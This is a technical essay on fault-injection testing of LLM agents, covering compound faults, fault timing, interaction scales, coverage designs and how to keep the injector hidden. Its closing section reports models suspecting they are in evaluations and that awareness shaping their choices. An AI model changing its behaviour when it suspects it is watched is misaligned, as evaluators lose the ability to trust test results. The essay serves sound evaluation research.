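Other agents probably do most to limit a fault when they have independent information. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put factual errors into questions that require reading several documents, and tested three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when the error was in the input that all the agents shared. The drop was larger partly because more agents read the error, but voting and debate also work less well when every participant has read the same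 false statement. A tester should therefore report faults in shared inputs separately from faults that reach one agent.

### Whether the architecture or the model matters more

AgentChaos has 65 fault configurations. Of these, 48 come from six kinds of fault: server errors, timeouts, and empty, truncated, garbled or wrongly formatted replies. Each kind can affect either the text of a reply or its tool calls, and can occur once, on every call, on 30 percent of calls at random, or on the first three calls. Nine more configurations vary the fault's position, and the other eight are compound scenarios.

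The researchers tested five agent systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Seed-1.8, none of which is still current. The table shows how many percentage points four of the systems lost, on average across the fault configurations, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (pipeline) | 48.61 | 49.32 | 46.48 | 46.76 |
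| MAD (debate) | 24.20 | 18.26 | 17.73 | 19.11 |
| AutoGen (writes and runs code in a loop) | 19.44 | 21.42 | 15.38 | 20.00 |
| EvoMAC (repeated rounds of collaboration) | 18.48 | 23.53 | 19.87 | 20.55 |

AgentChaos' web page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, states that the systems rank identically under all four models and that architecture determines robustness. Its own figures contradict the claim about ranking. MapCoder is the worst under every model, by 24 to 27 points, but the order of the other three varies. EvoMAC loses the least of all with Claude and the second most with GPT-5.2. Among these three, changing the model matters about as much as changing the architecture, so the large architectural effect comes from MapCoder's fragility. The fifth system, Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 points, but its result isn't comparable because it was tested on a different benchmark.

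A pipeline is plausibly fragile because each stage builds on the one before. MapCoder's planner hands its work to a coder and then to a debugger, so a damaged plan affects everything that follows. In MAS-FIRE, Jia and colleagues found a similar weakness in MetaGPT, which also writes programs in a fixed sequence. They compared it with Table-Critic, a closed-loop system in which a judge checks each answer and sends bad ones back for correction, and with Camel, in which two agents work through a dialogue. They injected 15 types of fault and used GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since replaced.

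The paper's main score is the share of tasks solved in clean runs that the system still solves after a fault is injected. When the fault made a plan impossible to carry out, MetaGPT's score fell as low as 44 percent, while Table-Critic's stayed above 89. This gap of about 45 points seems to be the basis for the paper's claim that closed-loop designs neutralise over 40 percent of the faults that cripple linear ones. But MetaGPT wrote programs and Table-Critic answered questions about tables, so the difference in tasks may explain some of the gap.

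Jia and colleagues also sort the defences they observed into four tiers:

- **Mechanism:** the system's structure catches the problem, for example through automatic retries or a review loop. When these defences responded to faulty tool calls, they corrected the call every time, although some of the tasks still failed.
- **Rule:** fixed code handles the problem. MetaGPT's filters dealt with every duplicated, looping or misdirected message.
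- **Prompt:** an agent's instructions keep it to its proper role despite the fault.
- **Reasoning:** the model itself notices that something is wrong. This was the main defence against false facts and contradictory or vague instructions.

The tiers help a tester work out which part of the system saved a run.

A stronger model sometimes did worse. In one test, the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to trust every answer and then corrupted the answers. The system's score was 71 percent with DeepSeek-V3 and 6 percent with GPT-5, which followed the bad instruction more strictly. It's debatable whether this shows poor fault tolerance, since an agent that ignores its instructions isn't generally more reliable. Before injecting a fault into a prompt, the tester has to decide whether obeying the faulty instruction counts as a failure.

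*When Messages Go Wrong* gives a cleaner comparison, because every arrangement of agents did the same 100 tasks. In the sequential arrangement, a planner instructs a worker, whose results go to a verifier and then to a deciding agent. In the hierarchical arrangement, one supervisor plans, checks and decides. The "flat" arrangement is the sequential chain, but it also sends the worker's results directly to the deciding agent. On a matched set of 1,408 faulty cases, switching to the flat arrangement recovered 19.3 to 27.0 percent of failures, while switching the model recovered 0.2 to 4.5 percent. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and two fairly small Qwen models, so a frontier model might recover more, though it still couldn't use a message it never received.

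The flat arrangement's advantage depends heavily on where the researchers injected the fault. This arrangement has an extra link that carries a copy of the worker's results past the interceptor. When the fault removed the worker's final handoff, the flat arrangement succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the others. When a message went missing earlier, the difference was less than one point. Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the final handoff, which favoured the flat design. When the researchers let the fault reach both routes in a follow-up test, the flat arrangement failed all 18 runs. The study therefore shows the value of a second route that the fault can't reach, and testers should vary where the fault enters before ranking designs.

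### When the fault strikes

An early fault can affect more of the task, but it also leaves the agent more time to recover. In AgentChaos's tests, a single early fault lowered a pipeline's pass rate by as much as 83.87 percent, presumably because later stages could not redo the damaged work.

*When Messages Go Wrong* shows what happens when an agent can go back for lost data. In one set of administrative web tasks, sequential and hierarchical arrangements of agents still succeeded in 35 to 76 percent of runs when a tool result went missing during the search, but never when the final handoff went missing. The researchers examined 110 of the runs with a lost tool result. In 82 of them, the agents later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed. No agent made another tool call after the final handoff was lost.

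If a fault occurs after an irreversible action, such as a payment, a retry may repeat the action. As in the booking run, the agent can't tell from a timeout alone whether its request took effect. A tester should inject timeouts both before and after the action, because an agent that always retries will fail only when the timeout comes after it.

Xu also tested this case in his replay experiment. When the reply was lost or delayed after an action had taken effect, simpler versions of the software repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the version with full protection never did. The experiment used no live model, so these figures don't show how often an agent would check before repeating an action.

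Planning a fault for a particular stage of a conversation doesn't reliably control when it occurs. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* planned its faults for roughly the middle of each conversation, but 42 percent occurred at the first or second step. Timeouts and corrupted values typically occurred at step 2, and missing tools and renamed parameters at step 5, so differences between fault types in that experiment may partly reflect timing.

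Random injection also exposes agents that carefully check their work to more faults, because checking takes more calls. If each call has a 20 percent chance of a fault, an agent that makes 5 calls has a 33 percent chance of avoiding faults, while one that makes 15 has about a 4 percent chance. Tying the fault to an event, such as the first successful payment, avoids both problems, because every agent that reaches the event meets the same fault at the same point in its work.

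## Combining faults so that they build on one another

Researchers use "compound" to describe several ways of combining faults, and results from one may reveal little about the others. Two changes to the same reply may be no harder to handle than one, but a fault that occurs while the agent is recovering from another can be much harder because it may disable the check the agent was relying on.

### Five designs called "compound"

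The booking agent could encounter any of these:

1. **Several alterations of one response.** The airline's reply arrives late and with half its text missing.
2. **Independent faults at once.** The airline's tool times out while the hotel's tool, for an unrelated reason, shows last month's prices.
3. **Faults with a shared cause.** An expired password locks the agent out of the airline, the hotel and the itinerary.
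4. **A fault during recovery.** The flight change times out, and the itinerary that the agent opens to check it is out of date.
5. **A collapse that outlasts its trigger.** The airline allows ten calls a minute and counts rejected calls towards the limit. After a brief outage, the harness's rapid retries keep the agent over the limit, although the airline's system is working again.

Each of the eight compound scenarios in AgentChaos alters only one model response. Three make two changes to that response: one delays it and turns it into an error, one removes its tool calls and inserts a content-filter notice, and one cuts it short and marks it as having reached the length limit. The other five make a single change, such as adding a delay or replaying the previous response. A second change can make a fault easier to handle. For example, a harness can detect the length-limit mark and request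 the rest of the answer, but a shortened response without the mark may look complete.

The project's headline result is that compound faults lowered the pass rate of MapCoder, the pipeline of agents, by up to "86.36%". The package page for AgentChaos defines the measure as the pass rate without the fault minus the pass rate with it, so the figure is in percentage points. MapCoder must have solved at least 86 percent of the tasks without the fault and at most 14 percent with it. This worst-case figure doesn't show that combining the faults caused the drop. To show that, the tester would have to compare a shortened reply alone with a shortened reply that also carries the mark. A single early fault had already lowered the pass rate by up to 83.87, apparently on the same scale.

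Independent faults are easy to produce by chance. *MA-Mesh* (2026) tests teams of agents by stopping an agent or corrupting its prompt or what it passes to others. It draws each kind of fault separately for each agent, so one agent may get all three and another none. If each fault had a 20 percent chance of being injected, a team of four agents would get two or more faults in nearly three quarters of runs. But any particular combination would be rare, so a tester who wants to study one has to schedule it.

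*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) schedules its faults. It tests agents on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The agents know that something is wrong, because their job is to find it, but they aren't told what it is. In one problem, a bad setting stops a monitoring service from starting, and a wrong port number makes users' requests fail. Neither fault affects the other. The agent should fix the port first, because users never see the monitoring service.

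When faults have **a shared cause**, the agent has to connect the symptoms. Clark and colleagues define correlated failures as several components failing together because of a common cause or dependency. If three tools refuse access in the same minute, a good agent suspects the password they share instead of looking for substitutes. Shared causes also weaken backups. Suppose two data sources are each down 5 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.25 percent of the time, but if the same outages cause all the failures, that rises to 5 percent. A schedule that draws every fault independently will therefore make an agent's fallback look more reliable than it is.

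**A fault during recovery** can only occur once the agent has started recovering, so the tester triggers it on an event, such as the first time the agent opens the itinerary after a timeout. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* cites FATE and DESTINI, a 2011 framework from distributed-systems research for testing how cloud systems recover.

This design creates a problem for scoring, because an agent that misses the first fault never encounters the second. The repository for IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* toolkit describes leaving out tasks in which the planned fault never fired. That works reasonably well when every agent is equally likely to trigger the fault, but it can reverse a comparison when the second fault depends on the agent's response to the first. Suppose agent X notices the first fault in 90 of 100 runs and succeeds in 45 of those, while agent Y notices it in 30 of 100 and succeeds in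 20. All the other runs fail. If the tester counts only runs in which both faults fired, Y looks better (67 percent against 50), even though X succeeds more than twice as often over all 100 runs.

**A collapse that outlasts its trigger** is what engineers call a *metastable failure*. A temporary disturbance pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own behaviour then keeps it there. Clark and colleagues produce one in a hotel-reservation application:

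1. They set the application to give up on an internal request after 50 milliseconds and to retry up to 30 times.
2. They send it 3,000 requests a second, which leaves little spare capacity.
3. They briefly overload the processors, and requests begin to time out.
4. Each request can now become as many as 31 attempts, or up to 93,000 calls a second in total.
5. The processors recover, but the retries keep the service too busy to answer within 50 milliseconds, so the timeouts continue.

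Before using such a scenario, the tester should run it with no agent and confirm that the system stays degraded after the trigger ends. Otherwise, an agent that merely waits may get credit for a repair. The tester should also test whether the agent's repair holds. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) does this by restarting the affected service or firing the fault's trigger again after the agent has finished.

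### What agents found when two causes interacted

Clark and colleagues ran Stratus, an agent specialised for this work, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex three times on each of 90 problems. They tested Stratus with two models. Without background disturbances, the share of runs in which the agent both diagnosed the problem correctly and repaired it ranged from 27.4 percent for Stratus with Kimi K2.5 to 60.7 percent for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

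Thirteen of the problems use kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, including compound failures and hardware faults. Claude Code's rate was 60.8 percent on problems taken from earlier benchmarks and 28.2 percent on these thirteen. Codex's rate fell from 57.8 to 15.4 percent, and the rate for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63.7 to 17.9 percent. Compounding can't be the only cause, because the thirteen problems also include single faults that are hard to diagnose. In one, a disk returned occasional read errors, and no agent suggested testing the disk. The sample is also small, at 39 runs per agent. With harmless disturbances added, which should make the work harder, Claude Code's rate on the same problems rose to 48.7 percent.

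The diagnoses are more informative than the rates. Each metastable problem pairs a bad application setting, such as too many retries, with a limit on processor or memory use that leaves the system without spare capacity. The setting shows up in the records of individual requests, but the limit produces no error, so an agent can find it only by inspecting the configuration. Agents reliably found the setting and almost never found the limit. In one run, Codex found the limit but dismissed the setting as a side effect. No agent explained how the two interacted.

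When a fault produces no errors, an agent can also invent a false cause. In another problem, a setting made programs clear unused memory far too often on a system with little spare capacity. One agent noticed a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two services and reported that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction. There was no such rule, and the agent never looked at the memory setting.

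Clark and colleagues attribute many errors to a greedy approach, in which the agent treats the first plausible anomaly as the cause and then interprets later evidence to fit. This matters more when several faults are active, because the first anomaly is less likely to be the important one. In one problem, a database had the wrong password. Some agents saw that the network connection worked and the login failed, but still blamed a memory shortage. One mentioned the password command several times before deciding that memory was the cause.

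Agents sometimes restored a metastable system without understanding it. They corrected the bad setting and restarted the affected services, which cleared the backlog of retries. Across all 90 problems, 22 to 62 percent of runs with a wrong diagnosis still ended in a successful repair, depending on the agent and on whether there were background disturbances. To find out whether an agent understood a combination of faults, a tester therefore has to ask for a diagnosis that names both causes and says how they interact.

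### How agents cope with more faults at once

SREGym gives an agent one incident at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a live application for about ninety minutes and injects a fault roughly once a minute for the first hour. The applications were two online shops and a train-ticket service.

A random seed determines which faults occur and when, so every agent faces the same schedule. A program draws the faults from a catalogue of 700, in proportions based on serious incidents at a large cloud provider. The rate at which faults arrive increases fourfold over the hour-long run. Each fault stays active for four to twelve minutes before the program removes it. On average, 5.8 to 6.5 faults were active at once, depending on the application, with peaks of 10 or 11.

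The agent gets a turn every two minutes, in which it receives the full alert history and has up to 110 seconds to investigate and act. The evaluation injects new faults between turns and starts the next turn only once they are in place. This keeps the order of events the same for every agent, even when installing a fault takes several minutes.

These are mostly independent faults active at the same time, but their symptoms overlap because services depend on one another. Between 39 and 76 percent of alerts, depending on the application, could have come from more than one active fault. Tian and colleagues validated each fault alone and note that other active faults may mask it. A tester who schedules overlapping faults should therefore also run the complete schedule without an agent and record which faults still produce symptoms.

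The best of the ten methods repaired 2.4 percent of the faults while they were active. It was a fixed script that uses no language model and responds to each type of alert with a set action. The best method with a language model repaired 2.3 percent. Keep-agent, which uses fixed rules to group alerts and a language model to diagnose them, was the only method to group a fault's alerts correctly, find its cause and repair it. It did so for one of 57 faults with one model and two of 59 with another.

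As the load grew, agents mostly responded by writing more reports. A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting went from 3.9 reports per turn to 35.5, while its lookups rose only from 8.9 to 13.8. Agents still grouped alerts fairly well late in the run, but they rarely used those groupings to make a repair.

Tian and colleagues also tested this simple agent, using Kimi K2.5, in some shorter runs with fewer faults. For each fault, the agent can earn credit for grouping, diagnosis and repair, in that order.

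| Faults per run | Number of runs | Score out of 100 | Alerts grouped correctly | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 38.9 | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 6 | 34.8 | 72.8% | 18.3% |
| About 60 | 3 | 25.4 | 69.4% | 0.6% |

Tian and colleagues caution that they did not isolate the effect of load, even though it looks clear here. The short runs also differed from the long runs in machines, software release, random seed, time between turns and how long each fault lasted. Fault duration may matter most. In the short runs, a fault lasted until the agent repaired it or the run ended, whereas in the long runs it disappeared after at most twelve minutes. When the simple agent repaired a fault in a long run, it typically took 709 seconds, which is almost twelve minutes, so many faults would have disappeared by then even if each had occurred alone.

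In one case, a faulty deployment had broken a service, and the right repair was to return it to its previous version. Claude Code, running on Kimi K2.5, identified the service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the safety rules blocked. It reached the right repair at minute 52, too late to take effect before the deadline at minute 54, when the program removed the fault.

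The seed also has a large effect. On one of the shops, the simple agent scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 with three seeds, though one of those runs also used different machines. The four-point difference between five and ten faults could therefore easily be chance. The fall in repairs from 50 percent to 0.6 percent is much too large to be chance, since the three seeds gave repair rates between 1.7 and 5.1 percent. To find out how much of the fall comes from load, a tester would change only the number of faults active at once, keeping the fault lifetimes the same.

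The researchers used two low-cost models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, to keep each run under $8, and they acknowledge that more capable models exist. The near-zero repair rates therefore don't establish a limit on agents in general. Fu and colleagues included stronger models in their tests and allowed up to an hour for each task, and their best configuration passed 64.3 percent of trials.

### Testing whether faults make each other worse

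A run with two faults will usually go worse than a run with one. To show that the faults compound, the tester has to compare the result with what the two faults would do if they acted independently. This takes four conditions: clean runs, runs with only fault A, runs with only fault B, and runs with both.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 0.90 of clean runs, 0.72 of runs with A and 0.63 of runs with B. There are two common ways to calculate the expected result for both. The multiplicative method assumes that each fault leaves a fixed fraction of successes intact:

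0.90 × (0.72 ÷ 0.90) × (0.63 ÷ 0.90) = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.504

The additive method subtracts the two losses from the clean rate:

0.90 − (0.90 − 0.72) − (0.90 − 0.63) = 0.90 − 0.18 − 0.27 = 0.45

If the agent succeeds in 0.48 of runs with both faults, the result is worse than expected on the multiplicative scale and better than expected on the additive one. From the same data, one tester could report that the faults compound and another that they partly cancel out.

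Even when two faults don't interact, their combined effect depends on how much the sets of tasks they break overlap. Out of 100 tasks, the agent solves 90 in clean runs. Fault A alone breaks 18 of these, and fault B alone breaks 27. With both faults injected, the agent still solves 63 if every task A breaks is also broken by B. It solves about 50 if the overlap is what chance would produce, and 45 if there is no overlap. A result of 48 is therefore consistent with two faults that don't interact and break mostly different tasks.

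A result below 45, however, would mean that some tasks the agent completes under either fault alone fail under both, because 45 would survive even if the faults broke entirely separate tasks. This reasoning assumes that an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task, which often isn't true, but it makes the additive figure a more demanding threshold in this example. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the results and report both scales. Telling 0.48 from 0.504 would take well over a thousand runs with both faults.

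Comparing totals can still hide an interaction, because the two faults may compound on some tasks while their effects overlap on others. A more direct method is to give the agent the same tasks in all four conditions and count those it completes with no fault and with each fault alone, but fails with both.

*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) made both comparisons, but with difficult behaviours by simulated patients rather than software faults. Five models acted as doctors and questioned a patient played by Claude Opus 4.5. The patient might invent symptoms, withhold facts, deny findings, speak incoherently or try to dominate the conversation. Each model handled 85 cases under 17 conditions, six of which paired two behaviours, making 7,225 conversations in total.

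The table shows average diagnostic accuracy across the five models. Both expected values are calculated from the accuracy under each behaviour alone. Accuracy with a cooperative patient was 78.8 percent.

| Pair of behaviours | Observed | Multiplicative expectation | Additive expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating and withholding | 40.2% | 49.4% | 46.6% |
| Fabricating and incoherent | 40.9% | 58.1% | 58.8% |
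| Fabricating and denying | 37.4% | 49.1% | 46.1% |
| Withholding and dominating | 67.3% | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Withholding and incoherent | 69.2% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| Withholding and denying | 60.0% | 59.9% | 58.6% |

All three pairs that include fabrication fall well below both expectations, so the choice of scale doesn't affect the conclusion. The other three pairs come close to their expectations or exceed them.

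The case-by-case comparison shows the same pattern. Among cases that a model diagnosed correctly with a cooperative patient and under each behaviour alone, 40.9 percent failed under pairs that included fabrication, compared with 11.1 to 15.6 percent under the other pairs. Each model saw each case only once per condition, so some of these failures are due to chance, and the rate for pairs without fabrication gives a rough estimate of how many.

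The behaviours combined in the case of a patient with a harmless form of vertigo, in which certain head movements set off short spells of dizziness. All five models still learned enough to diagnose him when he only exaggerated how long the spell had lasted, and their questions drew out the missing facts when he only withheld information. When he did both, he withheld the facts that would have exposed the exaggeration, and four of the five models wrongly diagnosed a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain.

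A tester can look for the same pattern in an agent's tools. If one fault makes a tool return the wrong stock count, the most harmful fault to add may be one that disables the warehouse report the agent would have used to check it, even if neither fault does much harm alone.

Testing faults one at a time and keeping only the harmful ones would miss some of these pairs. Average accuracy was slightly higher with incoherent speech alone than with a cooperative patient (81.2 percent against 78.8), but incoherent speech combined with fabrication produced the largest shortfall in the table.

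In MedDialBench, a language model plays the patient, so its fabrications may differ between the single and combined conditions. In one combined case, the patient made up a headache and a stiff neck, and four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. Some of the extra harm may therefore come from stronger lies rather than from the combination. A tester who alters tool results can avoid this problem by returning exactly the same wrong value in both conditions.

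### Choosing which combinations to run

The number of possible combinations grows quickly as a tester adds faults to each run. *AgentCheck* has 12 fault types with ten scenarios for each, or 120 trials per agent. Those 12 types make 66 pairs. If a run has three different faults and their order matters, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible sequences. Testing each sequence in ten scenarios would take 13,200 trials per agent, and varying where the faults enter would add more.

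Counting where each fault is placed makes the number of combinations larger still. SREGym has 3,623 workable pairings of a fault with a component, and its 90 problems use about 2.5 percent of them. There are more than 6.5 million ways to choose two of these pairings, but many involve components of different applications and could not occur in the same problem.

Software testers often avoid running every combination by using *pairwise coverage*, in which every pair appears together in at least one run. A run with three faults covers three pairs, so 24 well-chosen runs can cover all 66 pairs of 12 faults. If the tester also repeats each run with its faults in reverse order, 48 runs cover every pair in both orders.

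The same method works for placement. Suppose the booking agent uses four tools, each of which can work normally, fail loudly or fail silently. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, but nine runs are enough to cover every pair of conditions:

| Run | Airline | Hotel | Itinerary | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| 2 | normal | loud | loud | loud |
| 3 | normal | silent | silent | silent |
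| 4 | loud | normal | loud | silent |
| 5 | loud | loud | silent | normal |
| 6 | loud | silent | normal | loud |
| 7 | silent | normal | silent | loud |
| 8 | silent | loud | normal | silent |
| 9 | silent | silent | loud | normal |

The runs include all nine combinations of conditions for any two tools. For example, the airline and hotel tools both have a silent fault in run 9.

Pairwise coverage can expose a failure without identifying its cause. If run 9 fails, the cause may be any of its three faults, any pair of them, or all three together. To narrow it down, the tester can remove one fault at a time and repeat the run. A pair counts as covered only if both faults took effect. If the airline's loud fault makes the agent give up at once, the tester learns nothing from run 6 about the hotel or the payment tool. Pairwise coverage can also miss problems that need three particular faults,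 or faults that interact only when they occur a few seconds apart.

Testers can use the remaining runs for the combinations most likely to cause harm. *When Messages Go Wrong* describes *lineage-driven fault injection*, which targets the dependencies most likely to invalidate an outcome. For an agent, the tester can list everything that supported the final answer in a successful clean run. If the agent read a price from one tool and confirmed it with another, breaking only one tool may do little, but breaking both removes all the support. Choosing pairs this way lets the tester target the agent's weak points in a few runs, but the tester shouldn't present the resulting failure rate as typical.

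Nuclear regulators have long had to compose scenarios that test people with many events. In the United States, applicants for a reactor operator's licence work through simulated events that include equipment failures. The rules are in a standard called NUREG-1021. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists Revision 12 as the newest version on its page *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors (NUREG-1021)*. Under an earlier revision, reviewers use an NRC checklist to confirm that each set of scenarios contains the required number of normal operations, instrument and component failures, and transients (disturbances to the plant). Every applicant must also face at least one new or significantly modified scenario.

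Reviewers judge a proposed exam event by event. *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, Revision 12 (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021), gives an example in which reviewers find 3 of 33 scenario events and 4 of 15 separate short tasks unsatisfactory, or 7 of 48 items (14.6 percent). Revision 12 also changed the method for handling critical tasks, according to the NRC's answers to questions about it.

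An agent tester could borrow much of this. A quota for each kind of fault stops a random schedule from filling with timeouts, and checking each event separately catches a faulty one in an otherwise sound scenario. The tester can also decide in advance which actions are critical, such as never paying for the same flight twice. An agent test, however, may run the same schedule hundreds of times, so the tester can remove a single event and measure how that changes the agent's handling of the others.

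## Keeping the faults unannounced

Testers usually tell the agent nothing about the fault schedule, because an agent that expects trouble checks its work more carefully than it normally would. But the agent can still find out about the faults by itself or guess that it is in a test, and either can change the result.

### Four things an agent might know

An agent may have any of these pieces of knowledge without having all the others:

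- **That faults can occur.** If the booking agent's instructions mention that tools sometimes fail, it will probably check more often. The test then measures how well it finds faults when asked to look, and no longer whether it looks unprompted.
- **Which kinds occur.** An agent that knows about false confirmations can open the itinerary after every change and check nothing else. Its score will overstate how well it copes with faults that nobody described.
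- **When they occur.** If the fault always hits the first payment, the agent can check that one call and trust the rest.
- **That it is being tested.** This can move the score in either direction. The agent may take extra care because it expects a grade, or take risks because it believes no real traveller is waiting.

In SRE-Marathon, for example, the agents know that their job is to keep a service running, but nobody tells them when a fault begins.

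### What a warning changes

ToolMaze provides the clearest measurement of how warning agents about failures affects their performance. Zhu and colleagues ran its faulty tasks once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt that warned of tool failures. For five of the nine models, the table shows the percentage of tasks completed or rightly abandoned under each prompt.

| Model | Clean | Loud transient | Silent transient | Silent persistent |
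|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 → 76.25 | 49.00 → 75.50 | 5.75 → 27.75 | 6.00 → 25.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 → 68.75 | 59.75 → 65.25 | 6.75 → 43.25 | 9.00 → 34.00 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 → 74.75 | 60.00 → 66.25 | 8.00 → 14.75 | 8.50 → 17.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.00 → 44.50 | 42.25 → 48.75 | 3.25 → 9.50 | 2.25 → 6.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.50 → 55.50 | 36.50 → 44.25 | 9.50 → 9.25 | 7.25 → 9.00 |

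With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost as well on loud transient faults as on clean tasks, so it was evidently able to handle these faults, though it often didn't without the warning. Its score on silent transient faults rose nearly fivefold but stayed below 28 percent. MiniMax-M2.7 gained almost nothing on silent faults, which suggests that it can't recognise most of the bad values even when it is looking for them.

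The warning also changes which model scores highest. Without it, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both averaged about 31 percent across all four kinds of fault, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 26 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 22. With it, Gemini led with 46 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44, Sonnet with 42 and DeepSeek with 41.

Besides warning the agent, the prompt tells it to check that the expected fields are present and the values are reasonable, mentions that other combinations of tools may work, and tells it to stop and report if nothing does. Its example of a good report even describes a pricing tool that returned corrupted data after a retry. The standard prompt requires the agent to complete every part of the task and gives no advice about stopping. Some of the gain therefore comes from instructions and some from permission to give up. To measure the effect of knowledge alone, a tester would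 add to the standard prompt only the opening statement that tools may fail or return unexpected data.

The clean scores also don't appear to show whether the warning harms an agent's performance or causes more false alarms when all the tools work. Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only on tasks with faults, so both clean scores appear to come from the standard prompt. If so, the differences between them, which were up to 3.5 percentage points across the nine models, only show how much a score varies by chance.

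### The same error, delivered differently

An agent also learns about a fault from the way the error reaches it. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote a short note that described the failed call and gave one sentence of guidance, for example that retrying wouldn't help and the agent should tell the user. They kept the wording the same and varied where the note appeared and whether the failed call stayed in the conversation.

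When an error could not be fixed, such as a refused permission, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95 percent of cases if it saw the original error and no note. When the researchers removed the failed call and attached the note to the user's request, it stopped in 2 percent. When they left the failed call in place and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did not stop correctly in any of 60 cases when the failed call was removed and the note was attached to the user's request, even with the added instruction "Do not call any tool again."

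Most models were much less sensitive to this change. Without the two Llama models, the average difference between the two placements was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Moving the error out of the tool's result affected more models. Five of six models repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases when a temporary error stayed in the tool's result, but almost always acted correctly when the researchers restated the error in a note.

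A tester should put an injected error in the same place the agent's own harness would put a real one. An injector that presents errors more prominently gives the agent a hint it won't get in real use. When two agents use different harnesses, part of the difference in their scores may come from how each harness presents errors.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much it helps to know which kind of fault has occurred. Woo and colleagues built the note into the software that runs the model, and this software had to detect each failure and guess its type. On ToolMaze's loud faults, this raised success by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. The software gave the right guidance for only 29.8 percent of the errors. A version that was given the exact type of every injected fault raised success by a further 16.8 and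 18.5 points, respectively, even though it put its guidance in the tool's result, where guidance usually helps less.

Neither version had a measurable effect on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. Those tasks take several turns and the score depends on the final state, so correcting one step may not change the outcome.

### Hiding the injector

An agent with a command line can list running programs, read settings and open log files. A process called "fault-injector" would reveal that faults are being injected, and a readable copy of the fault schedule would show which faults are coming and when. The tester should run the injector where the agent can't inspect it and keep the schedule and the injector's log on a separate system.

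In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues keep the true cause of each fault in a record that the agent never sees. They also remove the injector's activity from the monitoring data, because an agent whose job is to read that data would soon find it. For some faults, the researchers write a plausible software change that contains a bug, check that it passes the service's tests, and release it through the normal process. These faults need little disguise, because an agent that looks through the history finds an update that broke something, as it would after a real mistake.

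Labels can also leak through less obvious places, such as folder names. *When Agentic Executions Fail* tests models that diagnose faults by reading finished traces, which the researchers had sorted into folders by type of fault. They therefore withheld the folder names from the models and removed the injection markers from the traces. The same precaution applies to any agent that can read traces of earlier runs.

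Only 25 of those 275 traces are clean, so a reader who always assumed a fault would be right 91 percent of the time. That does little harm when the task is to name the fault, but an agent test needs a larger share of clean runs, such as half, so that an agent can't score well by always assuming a fault.

Tying a fault to an event makes the comparison between agents fairer, but it also makes the timing harder to vary. A tester can do both by listing several suitable events, such as the first payment or the second search, and using the random seed to pick one for each run, with the same pick for every agent. Variation matters most when an agent keeps notes between runs, since it could otherwise learn the pattern.

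The tester should also not tell the agent that all the tools work. Leaving the faults out of the prompt is enough to keep them unannounced, and a false assurance would give the agent a reason to trust the tools.

To check the concealment, the tester can give a second agent the same access and ask it to investigate whether anything is interfering with the tools. The agent will find some of the faults, which is fine, but if it finds the injector, the tester needs to hide the injector better.

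### When the agent suspects a test

Removing every label doesn't help if the fault itself looks staged. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. A silent fault is often an inconsistent tool response, so the clue that should make the agent doubt the tool may also make it suspect a test. For example, an agent that sees a negative stock count should check the warehouse report. If it concludes instead that it is being tested, its next action may be poor evidence of what it would do in real use.

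Such suspicion is now common in some tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by tempting it to misbehave. A task such as changing a hotel booking may arouse less suspicion, but a tester should measure this rather than assume it.

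A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that developers should report both how often a model suspects a test and how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. Anthropic used tools that examine the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. cheema points out that readers still can't tell from this figure whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

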